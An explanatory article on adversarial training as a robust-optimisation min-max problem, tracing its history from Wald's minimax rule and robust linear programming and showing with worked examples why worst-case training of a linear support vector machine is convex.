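# Adversarial training as robust optimisation: the min-max formulation and its convex case for support vector machines

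## What does it mean to train a classifier against the worst case?

Adversarial training is a method of fitting a machine-learning model so that it still works when someone tampers with its inputs. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise its average error on a set of examples. In adversarial training, an opponent responds to each choice of parameters by altering the examples, within stated limits, to make the error as large as possible. The goal is to find parameters that keep the error small even on the altered examples. The method comes from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics concerned with decisions that must remain acceptable under every possibility in a given set. A computer can solve the resulting problem exactly for linear support vector machines, a classical family of models, but can usually only approximate a solution for neural networks.

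### Ordinary training, and how a small change defeats it

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the word counts of an email or the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns a label y. Its behaviour depends on parameters, written θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on input x when the true label is y. Ideally the learner would minimise the risk, which is the expected loss over the distribution that future inputs will come from. Nobody has that distribution, so the learner minimises the average over n collected examples instead:

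minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation, which trains a classifier to minimise its average loss on the collected data, relies on future inputs resembling those data. An opponent who chooses the inputs can break that assumption. For example, spam senders change their patterns from time to time to get past the filter, as Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) note in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*.

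The changes can be very small. Suppose a classifier sorts images of 28 by 28 pixels into two classes. It multiplies each of the 784 brightness values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, then adds up the results and a constant to get a score. The sign of the score determines the class. One greyish image scores +3. An opponent who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.005, but all 784 together lower it by 3.92, to −0.92, which flips the label. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.14.

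Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, considers this adding-up the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error) are not just numerical accidents. They affect more than toy models. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, list cases in which altered images made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and sent autonomous vehicles into the oncoming lane.

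### Linear classifiers and the hinge loss

The example uses a linear classifier, which has one weight for each input number, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. It assigns an input x the label sign(w·x + b), where w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The true label y is either +1 or −1, so y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The inputs with w·x + b = 0 form a flat boundary between the classes, which is a line when the inputs have two coordinates and a plane when they have three.

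Counting mistakes would be the obvious loss, but it is awkward to minimise. Most small adjustments to w leave the count exactly where it was, so the learner gets no hint about which way to go. The hinge loss does better:

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

An example with y(w·x + b) = 2 has a loss of 0. An example at 0.4 is on the correct side of the boundary but still has a loss of 0.6, and one at −1 has a loss of 2. The loss is zero only when the example is classified correctly with a margin of at least 1.

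A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained with this loss, usually with a penalty on the size of w. Xu and colleagues write the standard problem as

minimise over w and b: r(w, b) + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

where r is the penalty, typically a norm of w. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation. The textbook reason for it is that it restricts how complex the classifier can be, which keeps its error on new data close to its error on the training data.

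### Measuring a change

Limiting an opponent requires a way to measure the size of a change, which a norm provides. The ℓ1 norm of a change δ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. The changes of norm at most ε form a ball of radius ε, whose shape depends on the norm. In the plane, the ℓ2 ball is a disc. The ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, because each coordinate can change by up to ε regardless of the other. The ℓ1 ball is a square standing on its corner, because the two coordinates share a total allowance of ε.

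The dual norm translates the size of a change into its effect on a linear classifier. Written ‖w‖∗, it is the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of norm at most 1, in other words the most that a change of size 1 can move the score. A change of size ε can move the score by at most ε‖w‖∗. With w = (3, −4) the arithmetic is short:

| Norm that limits the change | Ball in the plane | Most effective change of size 1 | Shift in the score | Dual norm |
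|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | square on its corner | (0, −1) | 4 | ℓ∞ |
| ℓ2 | disc | (0.6, −0.8) | 5 | ℓ2 |
| ℓ∞ | upright square | (1, −1) | 7 | ℓ1 |

The same pairs hold in any number of dimensions, and *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) relies on them for fast training methods.

Zhao shows that the dual norm also gives the distance from an input x to the boundary of a linear classifier, which is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖∗. The image that scored +3 is therefore about 0.077 away from the boundary in the ℓ∞ norm, 2.1 away in ℓ2 and 60 away in ℓ1. The classifier's robustness on that image is defined only relative to a chosen norm.

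The geometric margin of a classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. Suppose some linear classifier labels every training example correctly. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change any predicted label, so the learner can fix the scale by requiring y(w·x + b) = 1 at the nearest example. That example then lies at distance 1/‖w‖∗ from the boundary, so the classifier with the smallest ‖w‖∗ has the widest margin. It also withstands the largest perturbation size ε before any training example can cross the boundary. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) uses this equivalence to turn known results about minimum-norm classifiers into results about robust ones.

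### Why convexity matters

In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe define a convex set as one that contains the line segment between any two of its points, as a disc does but a ring does not. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex problem asks for the minimum of a convex function over a convex set.

In a convex problem every local minimum is a global one, though several parameter settings may tie for it. Suppose the learner has reached parameters from which no small step lowers the loss, while some distant parameters have a lower loss. The straight line between these two points on the graph slopes down from the learner's position, and because the loss is convex, its graph lies on or below that line. A small step towards the distant parameters therefore lowers the loss, which contradicts the assumption.

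The standard SVM is a convex problem. For a fixed example, the hinge loss is the larger of zero and 1 − y(w·x + b). Both are affine functions of w and b, so they are convex, and the larger of two convex functions is also convex. The SVM objective is the sum of these losses and a norm penalty on w, which is convex too, so the whole objective is convex.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training keeps the average of empirical risk minimisation but replaces the loss on each example with the worst loss within the opponent's reach:

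minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max over δ in S of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

The expression is easiest to read from the inside out. The altered input is xᵢ + δ. The label yᵢ stays the same because the allowed changes are assumed to be too small to turn the input into something else. A slightly brightened stop sign, for example, is still a stop sign. The uncertainty set S contains every change the adversary may make. In the inner maximisation, "max over δ in S", θ is fixed and the adversary picks the change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the learner searches for the θ that makes the average of these worst-case losses over the examples smallest. If S contains only the zero change, the expression reduces to ordinary training.

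Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this form standard for neural networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), using an expectation over the data distribution instead of the average. They describe the inner problem as attacking a given model and the outer problem as training a robust one, and they trace such problems back to the statistician Abraham Wald. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) had already described the same two-player setup for the hinge loss.

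The learner chooses θ first, and the adversary then responds with full knowledge of it. A small worst-case loss therefore guarantees a small loss under every change in S, including those made by attacks not yet invented. Mądry and colleagues give this as a main reason for starting from the formula rather than from a list of known attacks. With the hinge loss, if the worst-case loss on an example is below 1, no allowed change can flip its label. The average over training examples covers only those examples, and whether the guarantee extends to new ones is a separate statistical question.

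### What the adversary may do

The formula leaves open how S should look, how the examples share the adversary's budget, and whether the adversary moves individual points at all.

An ℓ∞ ball allows a slight change to every pixel at once, while an ℓ1 ball limits the total change across all pixels. For images, Mądry and colleagues want S to capture human judgements of similarity, but they settle for ℓ∞ balls and leave richer notions of similarity to later work. The ℓ∞ ball is a rough approximation, because shifting a sharp-edged picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks but can produce a very large ℓ∞ change. Zhao defends norm balls more modestly, arguing that they state the adversary's power explicitly, so others can reproduce the test.

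Under a per-example budget, the adversary may move every example by up to ε, independently of the others. With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.1, that permits 100 units of movement altogether. Under a total budget, the sizes of all the changes together may not exceed c, and the adversary can spend c on a single example or spread it thinly. The changes now compete with one another, so the maximum has to move outside the average:

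minimise over θ: max over (δ₁, …, δₙ) with Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Xu and colleagues object that per-example budgets, which they call box-type sets, let every example be perturbed in its worst direction at once, and that the resulting classifiers are too conservative. The strength of this objection depends on the threat. Measurement errors in a thousand records are unlikely to all take their worst values together. But an attacker who tampers with each incoming email has a separate budget for each one, so the per-example version seems the right model in that case.

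The adversary may also change the data distribution as a whole, as in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), where the learner minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a given ambiguity set. That set often contains every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the training data. This distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far. A DRO adversary can split an example, leaving most of its weight in place and moving a small part far away, which an adversary that moves individual points can't do. *Gaussian Robust Classification* falls between these two approaches. It replaces each training example with a random cloud of points and takes the expected hinge loss over the cloud, while an adversary acts on the clouds within bounds.

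### Altered inputs and corrupted training data

Security researchers distinguish attacks by when they happen. In the terminology of Vassilev and colleagues, evasion attacks modify the inputs of a deployed model, while poisoning attacks happen during training, when an attacker inserts or modifies training examples or tampers with the model itself.

In most work on adversarial training, the min-max formula is a model of evasion rather than poisoning, even though it alters training examples, as poisoning does. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that the learner has clean training data but expects altered inputs later, and so imitates those alterations on the training data. This fits the same label to a whole neighbourhood of each training example.

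Xu and colleagues also use the formula for data that is already corrupted. They assume that each observed input xᵢ includes a disturbance δᵢ, so the true input is xᵢ − δᵢ. The disturbances are unknown but have a known limit, so training has to account for every set of true inputs that could have produced the observed ones. If the uncertainty set is symmetric around zero, as every norm ball is, then xᵢ − δᵢ and xᵢ + δᵢ range over the same points. Training against past noise is then mathematically the same problem as training against future tampering.

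This covers only mild corruption, in which inputs are slightly displaced and labels stay intact. A poisoner may add examples or change labels, and also acts before the learner does, aiming to corrupt θ itself. Zhao warns that a defence against one threat need not work against the other. Adversarial training can make a model robust to small changes in each input and still leave it vulnerable to a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in the training set.

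### Linear machines and neural networks

For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the worst-case perturbation has an explicit formula when S is a norm ball. Substituting this formula into the objective removes the inner maximisation. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) points out that the resulting objective is convex in the weights and the constant, and therefore tractable.

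For neural networks, as Mądry and colleagues explain, the outer problem is not convex in θ and the inner problem is not concave in δ. A function is concave if its negative is convex, and any local maximum of a concave function is also a global one. In practice, researchers approximate the worst change with one or several gradient steps, using methods such as FGSM and PGD, and train the network on the altered examples. The search may find a harmful change that is not the worst one. So when an attack on a trained network fails, the network may be robust, or the attack may have been too weak.

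## Where did the min-max formulation come from?

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which judges decisions by their worst case, in papers from 1939 and 1945. A statistician has to pick a procedure without knowing the true state of the world, and each procedure has an expected loss, or risk, in each possible state. The minimax rule is to pick the procedure whose largest risk is smallest. It doesn't require probabilities for the states.

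Suppose a coin with unknown probability p of landing heads is tossed 100 times and lands heads k times. The obvious estimate of p is k/100. Its expected squared error is p(1 − p)/100, which peaks at 0.0025 for a fair coin. The minimax estimate is (k + 5)/110, whose expected squared error is about 0.0021 whatever p is. This is smaller than the obvious estimate's error only when p lies between roughly 0.29 and 0.71, and it is much larger for a coin that nearly always lands heads. The minimax estimate also pulls every answer towards one half, much as a norm penalty pulls weights towards zero.

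### Linear programmes with uncertain data

In 1973 A. L. Soyster brought worst-case reasoning to linear programming. A linear programme chooses quantities x to maximise c·x subject to constraints Ax ≤ b. (Here x plays the role that θ plays in training.) In production planning, a row of A might list the machine hours that each product needs, and the matching entry of b the hours available. Soyster let each column of A lie anywhere in a known convex set and required x to satisfy the constraints in every case. He showed that when the quantities in x cannot be negative, it is enough to replace each coefficient by its largest possible value, which gives another linear programme.

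Suppose a plan makes one unit of each of 200 products, and each unit is expected to take 10 hours but could take an hour more or less. The expected total is 2,000 hours. Soyster's method reserves 2,200, enough for every product to overrun by the full hour. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call this model "extremely conservative" for that reason. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, likewise object that the planner gives up too much profit under normal conditions in return for the protection.

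### The robust counterpart

Little followed until the late 1990s, when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, and independently Laurent El Ghaoui and co-workers, rebuilt the approach on newer algorithms for convex problems. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski define the robust counterpart of an uncertain problem as the same problem with every constraint enforced for every value of the data in an uncertainty set U. For a linear programme, each constraint becomes

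a·x ≤ b for every (a, b) in U

Robust optimisation was developed for constraints that must not be violated even slightly. A small unplanned change in the forces on a bridge, for example, can cause violent displacements.

The min-max problem is also a robust counterpart. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) point out in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* that one can always move an uncertain objective f(x, u) into the constraints by minimising a new variable t subject to f(x, u) ≤ t for every u in U. For a given x, the smallest t that satisfies these constraints is the maximum of f(x, u) over U.

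If U is continuous, the robust counterpart has infinitely many constraints, and a computer can handle them only if it can find the worst one. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski chose ellipsoids, for which this is easy. Let the row a range over ā + Pu, where ā is its nominal value, P is a fixed matrix and u is any vector with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1. Then a·x equals ā·x + u·(Pᵀx). The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so the second term is at most ‖Pᵀx‖₂, and the whole family of constraints reduces to one:

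ā·x + ‖Pᵀx‖₂ ≤ b

This constraint is convex. The resulting problem, a conic quadratic programme, takes about as much computation as a linear programme of similar size.

An ellipsoid also leaves out the corners of Soyster's box, where every error takes its worst value at once. In the example with 200 products, an ellipsoid of radius Ω requires a reserve of Ω√200 extra hours. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved that if the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the chance of exceeding the reserve is at most exp(−Ω²/2). Keeping that chance below 1% requires about 43 extra hours, compared with 200 for the box.

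Their example is a portfolio of 150 shares. The expected value of a dollar after one year rises evenly from about $1.15 for the first share to $1.20 for the last, but so does the possible deviation, from about 2 cents to 29. Maximising the expected return puts all the money into the last share, which loses 9% half the time. Soyster's box puts it all into the first share, which has the highest worst-case return. An ellipsoid of radius 1.5 leads to an equal split among all 150 shares, and this portfolio never earned less than 11% in 3,600 simulations with independent returns.

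The ellipsoid need not contain any outcome that can really happen. If every share always ends at the top or bottom of its range, an ellipsoid of radius 6 contains no possible outcome once there are more than 36 shares, yet the chance that the portfolio falls short of its protected value is below one in ten million. The uncertainty set in this work is therefore a way to set the level of protection. In adversarial training, the set is meant to describe what an attacker can do, so leaving out possible attacks is much more serious.

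### Limiting how many coefficients go wrong

Bertsimas and Sim wanted a less cautious method that stayed linear, partly because conic constraints are awkward when some decisions must be whole numbers. They let at most Γ coefficients in a constraint move to their worst values. Setting Γ to 0 ignores uncertainty, and setting it to the number of uncertain coefficients gives Soyster's method.

Suppose coefficient j can deviate by up to âⱼ. For a fixed plan x, the adversary picks the Γ coefficients that do the most damage. This looks like a search over subsets, but it has the same value as a small linear programme:

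maximise Σⱼ âⱼ|xⱼ|zⱼ subject to 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1 and Σⱼ zⱼ ≤ Γ

Every linear programme with a finite optimum has a dual, a second linear programme that has the same optimal value but minimises where the first maximises. Bertsimas and Sim replace the adversary's problem with its dual, so the planner can choose the dual variables and x together by solving one ordinary linear programme.

For 200 uncertain coefficients, they calculate that Γ = 33.9 keeps the chance of violating the constraint below 1%. The 0.9 lets one further coefficient move nine tenths of the way to its worst value. The factory therefore reserves about 34 extra hours. The saving disappears in small problems. With only five uncertain coefficients, the same guarantee requires full protection against all five.

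These percentages depend on the errors being independent. That assumption fails if a heatwave slows every machine at once, or if an opponent chooses the errors. Against an opponent, the planner's only remaining guarantee is the one for changes inside the set.

Robust optimisation was also attractive because it could be faster than stochastic optimisation, which works with a probability distribution for the data. For a portfolio of ten assets, Bertsimas and colleagues solved 600 robust problems in under ten minutes, while eight exact stochastic ones took about 5.2 hours. But they also warn that the robust counterpart of a convex problem is intractable in general. With a convex quadratic constraint, for example, the robust problem is tractable if the uncertainty set is a single ellipsoid but NP-hard if it is a polyhedron. Convexity in x is therefore not enough to make the problem tractable,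 because the inner maximisation can still be hard.

### Robust least squares

In 1997, El Ghaoui and Lebret worked out the case closest to machine learning, which is least squares. Least squares finds an x that minimises the length of the residual Ax − b. In a prediction problem, each row of A holds the inputs of one example, b holds the values to predict, and x holds the model's coefficients.

An adversary may now add a matrix Δ to A. The limit is on its Frobenius norm ‖Δ‖_F, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which may not exceed ρ. With all other norms Euclidean, the worst residual is

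max over ‖Δ‖_F ≤ ρ of ‖(A + Δ)x − b‖ = ‖Ax − b‖ + ρ‖x‖

The first half of the proof shows that no allowed change Δ can make the residual longer than ‖Ax − b‖ + ρ‖x‖. The new residual is (Ax − b) + Δx, so by the triangle inequality its length is at most ‖Ax − b‖ + ‖Δx‖. Each entry of Δx is the product of a row of Δ with x, which in absolute value is at most the length of that row times ‖x‖. Squaring these bounds and adding them gives ‖Δx‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖_F‖x‖ ≤ ρ‖x‖.

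Second, one allowed change does exactly this much damage. Let u be the residual Ax − b scaled to length 1, let v be x scaled to length 1, and take

Δ = ρuvᵀ

The perturbation ρuvᵀ has Frobenius norm ρ‖u‖‖v‖ = ρ, so the adversary may use it. Since vᵀx = ‖x‖, it adds ρ‖x‖u to the residual. The residual also points along u, so the two lengths add. If the residual is zero, any unit vector u works, and if x is zero, changing A has no effect.

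For example, let the residual be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let x = (2, 0) and ρ = 0.5. Then u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0), so Δ has first row (0.3, 0) and second row (0.4, 0). The new residual is (3.6, 4.8), which has length 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

Row i of the worst Δ is proportional to the residual of example i, so the largest perturbations go to the examples that the model already fits worst. This is possible because all rows share one limit. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) show in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* that if each row has its own limit, the worst Euclidean residual no longer splits into the old residual plus a penalty. They also extend the two-step proof above to many other pairs of norms.

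The regularisation penalty ρ‖x‖ follows from the min-max problem itself. Boyd and Vandenberghe note in the *Robust approximation* section of their textbook that the minimiser also solves the more familiar problem of minimising ‖Ax − b‖² + δ‖x‖² for some δ. Setting both gradients to zero gives δ = ρ‖Ax − b‖/‖x‖ at the solution, provided neither norm is zero, so δ depends on the data as well as on ρ.

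The same textbook illustrates the protection a robust fit can give with an example of 50 equations and 20 unknowns, in which two uncertain parameters change the matrix by around 10%. Depending on the parameters, the residual of the ordinary least-squares solution ranges from about 0.52 to 4.9, while that of the robust solution stays between 2.0 and 2.6.

In *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997) solved a similar problem in the same year. They contrasted it with total least squares, an older method for errors in A. Total least squares minimises over the correction Δ to make the equations fit better, whereas robust least squares maximises over Δ.

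### Robust statistics

Peter Huber and Frank Hampel developed robust statistics before most of this work, but they used "robust" in a different sense. Robust statisticians study how an estimate changes when part of the data comes from the wrong source. Hampel's influence function measures how far an estimate moves when a tiny share of the data is contaminated at a given point.

Robust statistics typically deals with contamination that makes a few data points arbitrarily wrong, while the norm balls of robust optimisation can make all of them slightly wrong. For example, the readings 10, 10.1, 9.9, 10.2 and 1,000 have a mean of about 208 and a median of 10.1. A robust statistician prefers the median because one wild reading can move the mean by any amount but barely moves the median. An adversary who may shift every reading by up to 0.1 can move either of them by at most 0.1, which gives no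 reason to prefer one to the other.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver observe that robust statisticians mostly change the loss function so that large errors count for less, while robust optimisation generally keeps the loss and adds a penalty. Xu and colleagues instead say that robust statistics analyses how robust a given method is, while robust optimisation converts a method into a robust one. That distinction is too sharp, since Huber also built new estimators. His best-known one, from 1964, solves a minimax problem over distributions in which a fixed small share of the data comes from an arbitrary symmetric source.

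### Opponents and noise in classification

Researchers brought worst-case thinking into classification in the 2000s to deal with both deliberate opponents and measurement error. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game. The spammer incurs a penalty for each change to a message and receives a reward if it gets through. The spammer knows the filter exactly and makes the changes that fool it with the smallest total penalty, as long as the reward exceeds that penalty. The filter's designer knows the penalties, assumes that the training messages are unaltered, and adjusts the filter to expect the altered spam.

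This is not yet the min-max problem, because the spammer maximises profit, which need not be the same as maximising the filter's loss, and faces prices instead of a fixed limit. The designer also moves last, after the spammer has responded to the original filter, whereas in the min-max problem the adversary moves last, after seeing the final classifier.

Chiranjib Bhattacharyya and co-workers (2004) had no opponent in mind. They dealt with noisy or missing features by describing each training example with a mean x̄ and a covariance matrix Σ instead of a single point. For a missing entry, the mean holds a guess based on the observed entries, and the covariance records how uncertain the guess is. The classifier has to reach its margin with a chosen probability, whatever distribution has that mean and covariance. For a probability of 90%, a Chebyshev inequality turns this requirement into

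y(w·x̄ + b) ≥ 1 + 3‖Σ^{1/2}w‖₂

with some slack for examples that cannot meet it. The same condition results from demanding the margin at every point of an ellipsoid around x̄, so a statement about probability becomes one about the worst case. Lanckriet and others had earlier described whole classes by their means and covariances.

Trafalis and Gilbert dropped probabilities and assumed only that each true input lies within a known distance of the measured one, in a chosen norm. They trained an SVM against the worst position of each point within that distance. Globerson and Roweis (2006) instead let an adversary delete a limited number of features from each example.

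Xu and colleagues point out that these robust classifiers kept the usual regularisation penalty and added an uncertainty set. That combination looks odd in light of robust least squares, where the penalty already protects against an adversary. An SVM with both may therefore be guarding against two adversaries, although its designers described only one.

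## Why is worst-case training of a linear SVM a convex problem?

Training an SVM against a per-example budget means solving

minimise over w and b: r(w, b) + Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b))

where r is the usual penalty on w and may be zero. Xu and colleagues trace this problem to Bhattacharyya, to Trafalis and Gilbert, and to others who wrote before them. It looks hard, because every candidate classifier comes with n separate maximisations, each over infinitely many changes. What makes it tractable is the formula for the adversary's best change.

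### The worst change to one example

Fix w and b, and call y(w·x + b) the margin of the example. A change δ turns it into

y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ)

The hinge loss never rises when the margin rises, so the adversary wants the margin to be as small as possible. By the definition of the dual norm, w·δ is at most ε‖w‖∗. It is also at least −ε‖w‖∗, because a norm ball that contains δ also contains −δ. The smallest possible margin is therefore y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗, and the worst hinge loss is

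max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖∗)

*Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen, 2026) proves the ℓ2 case this way.

To reach this loss, the adversary takes a vector v of norm 1 with w·v = ‖w‖∗ and sets δ = −yεv. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) shows how to construct v for any norm. In the ℓ2 norm, v is w scaled to length 1, so the example moves straight towards the boundary. In the ℓ∞ norm, v consists of the signs of the weights, so every coordinate moves by ε. In the ℓ1 norm, only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight moves, by the full ε.

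The formula for δ depends on the label but not on x. The adversary can therefore maximise the loss by moving all the positive examples by one vector and all the negative examples by the opposite vector. This pushes the two classes towards each other without changing the shape of either.

The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), also falls as the margin rises. The same δ is therefore the worst one, and the worst loss is

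log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖∗))

Antônio Ribeiro and colleagues state the result in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* for any convex loss that never increases as the margin grows. They also cover regression, where y is a number to predict and the loss grows with the absolute error |y − w·x|. In that case, the worst-case perturbation adds exactly ε‖w‖∗ to the absolute error.

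Take w = (2, −1), b = 0, x = (1, 0.5), y = +1 and ε = 0.2. The unaltered example has a margin of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

| Norm that limits the change | Worst change | Fall in margin | Worst margin | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change allowed | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.2, 0) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.18, 0.09) | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.30 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 |

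None of the three adversaries can flip the label. Only the ℓ∞ adversary pushes the margin below 1, which makes the hinge loss positive. The logistic loss rises in all three cases.

In the worst-case hinge loss, the term ε‖w‖∗ sits inside the maximum with zero, so an example far on the correct side of the boundary contributes nothing however large ‖w‖∗ is. A norm penalty outside the loss would add the same amount wherever the examples lay. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* shows that the adversary raises the average hinge loss by at least ε‖w‖∗ times the share of examples that already have a positive loss, and by at most ε‖w‖∗ times the share that have one after the attack. If ε‖w‖∗ is 0.6 and the attack raises the share of examples with a positive loss from 10% to 15%, the average loss rises by between 0.06 and 0.09.

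### Convexity in the parameters

For a norm ball, the worst-case loss is the ordinary hinge loss with ε‖w‖∗ added inside the maximum. This term is convex, so the loss remains convex. The problem would be convex even if no such formula existed.

Suppose two classifiers have worst-case losses of 2 and 4 on some example. Consider a third classifier whose parameters lie halfway between theirs, and let δ be the allowed change to the example that gives this third classifier its highest loss. For a fixed δ, the hinge loss is convex in w and b, so the third classifier's loss is at most the average of the other two classifiers' losses under the same δ. Those losses are at most 2 and 4, so the third classifier's worst-case loss is at most 3. The same argument, with a weighted average, applies to every other point on the line segment between any two classifiers, so the worst-case loss is convex in w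 and b.

The supremum of a family of convex functions (its maximum, or its least upper bound if no member attains one) is convex. The worst-case loss is therefore convex in w and b whether the uncertainty set is a ball, a ring or five isolated points. This also holds when the examples share a budget, because the total loss is convex in w and b for any fixed list of changes δ₁, …, δₙ.

The problem is convex because the adversary maximises the loss. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) compares this adversary, who deletes the most useful features, with feature selection, where the learner keeps the most useful ones. In feature selection the loss is a minimum over choices, and a minimum of convex functions is generally not convex. For example, (w − 1)² and (w + 1)² are both convex in w, but the smaller of the two has separate minima at 1 and −1 and a peak between them.

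### Computing the worst case

To evaluate this convex objective, the learner still has to solve the adversary's problem, which is to maximise the hinge loss over δ. This looks hard because the hinge loss is convex in δ as well as in w, and a convex function can have many local maxima. On a cube in 784 dimensions, each of the 2⁷⁸⁴ corners is a candidate for the maximum.

With a linear classifier, however, δ affects the loss only through the single number w·δ. The adversary only has to make y(w·δ) as small as possible, which is a linear problem. The support function of a set S gives the answer. For any vector v, it is the largest value of v·δ over the changes in S:

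σ(v) = max over δ in S of v·δ

The worst hinge loss for a general set is then

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + σ(−yw))

For a norm ball of radius ε, σ(−yw) equals ε‖w‖∗ for either label. For an asymmetric set, it can depend on the label. Suppose the adversary in the worked example may only increase each coordinate, by up to 0.2. For a positive example, it raises the second coordinate, whose weight is −1, lowering the margin by 0.2. For a negative example, it raises the first coordinate, whose weight is 2, lowering the margin by 0.4.

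Replacing the uncertainty set S with its convex hull changes neither the worst-case loss nor the trained classifier, because the two sets have the same support function. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of points in S, so its value of v·δ is the same weighted average of the values at those points and cannot exceed the largest of them. For instance, an adversary who must change every coordinate by exactly +0.2 or −0.2 can cause the same worst-case loss as one who may also choose any values in between. Using the hull can make computation easier, since a few inequalities may be enough to describe it even when S is a huge list of separate points.

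Globerson and Roweis describe a variant in which the adversary must delete the same K features from every training example. The learner's problem is still convex, because the worst-case loss is a supremum of convex functions, but the adversary's problem is hard. Its choice of features now affects all n margins, and a deletion that lowers one margin may raise another. Because each example has its own hinge, the total loss is no longer a linear function of the choice. Globerson and Roweis see no efficient way to find the worst subset unless there are few enough to try them all. With 57 features and K = 10, there are about 43 billion subsets.

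Having more than two classes causes a similar difficulty, because a change to the input then moves several scores together. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) applies worst-case training to the final, linear layer of a model. With two classes and the hinge or logistic loss, it replaces the adversary's problem with an exact convex expression. With more classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, its convex expression is only an upper bound on the worst case.

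### Writing the problem for a solver

General-purpose solvers accept convex problems in a few standard forms. The usual first step is to give each example's loss its own variable ξᵢ:

minimise over w, b and ξ: ½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + σᵢ

Here C weights the losses relative to the penalty, and σᵢ is the most the adversary can reduce the margin of example i. At the minimum, each ξᵢ equals the worst-case loss on example i. The shape of the uncertainty set determines how σᵢ enters the constraints.

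| What the adversary may do | Most it can take off the margin | Constraints needed |
|---|---|---|
| change each coordinate by up to ε (ℓ∞ ball) | ε times the sum of all \|wⱼ\| | linear |
| share ε among the coordinates (ℓ1 ball) | ε times the largest \|wⱼ\| | linear |
| move within an ellipsoid with matrix Σ and radius ω | ω‖Σ^{1/2}w‖₂ | second-order cone |
| delete K features | sum of the K largest values of y wⱼxⱼ | linear |

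For the ℓ∞ ball, we can add a variable uⱼ for each weight, with the constraints uⱼ ≥ wⱼ and uⱼ ≥ −wⱼ, so that uⱼ is at least |wⱼ|. We then replace σᵢ with ε times the sum of the uⱼ. This doesn't change the optimum, because making uⱼ larger than |wⱼ| can't reduce the losses. All the constraints are linear, so the result is a quadratic programme with the squared penalty, like the ordinary SVM, and a linear programme with an ℓ1 penalty or no penalty.

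An ellipsoid suits features with errors of different sizes. It contains the changes with δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ω², where the matrix Σ sets its shape. As in Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's linear programmes, the largest shift is a Euclidean norm, here ω‖Σ^{1/2}w‖₂. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (2026), which deals with a different application, gives the change that attains it:

δ = ωΣw / √(wᵀΣw)

Suppose the first of two features may be off by 2 and the second by only 0.1, and the weight vector is w = (1, 10). The ellipsoid with these half-widths lets the adversary shift the score by up to √(4 + 1), or about 2.2. A ball of radius 2, just wide enough for the first feature's error, would let the adversary shift the score by up to about 20.

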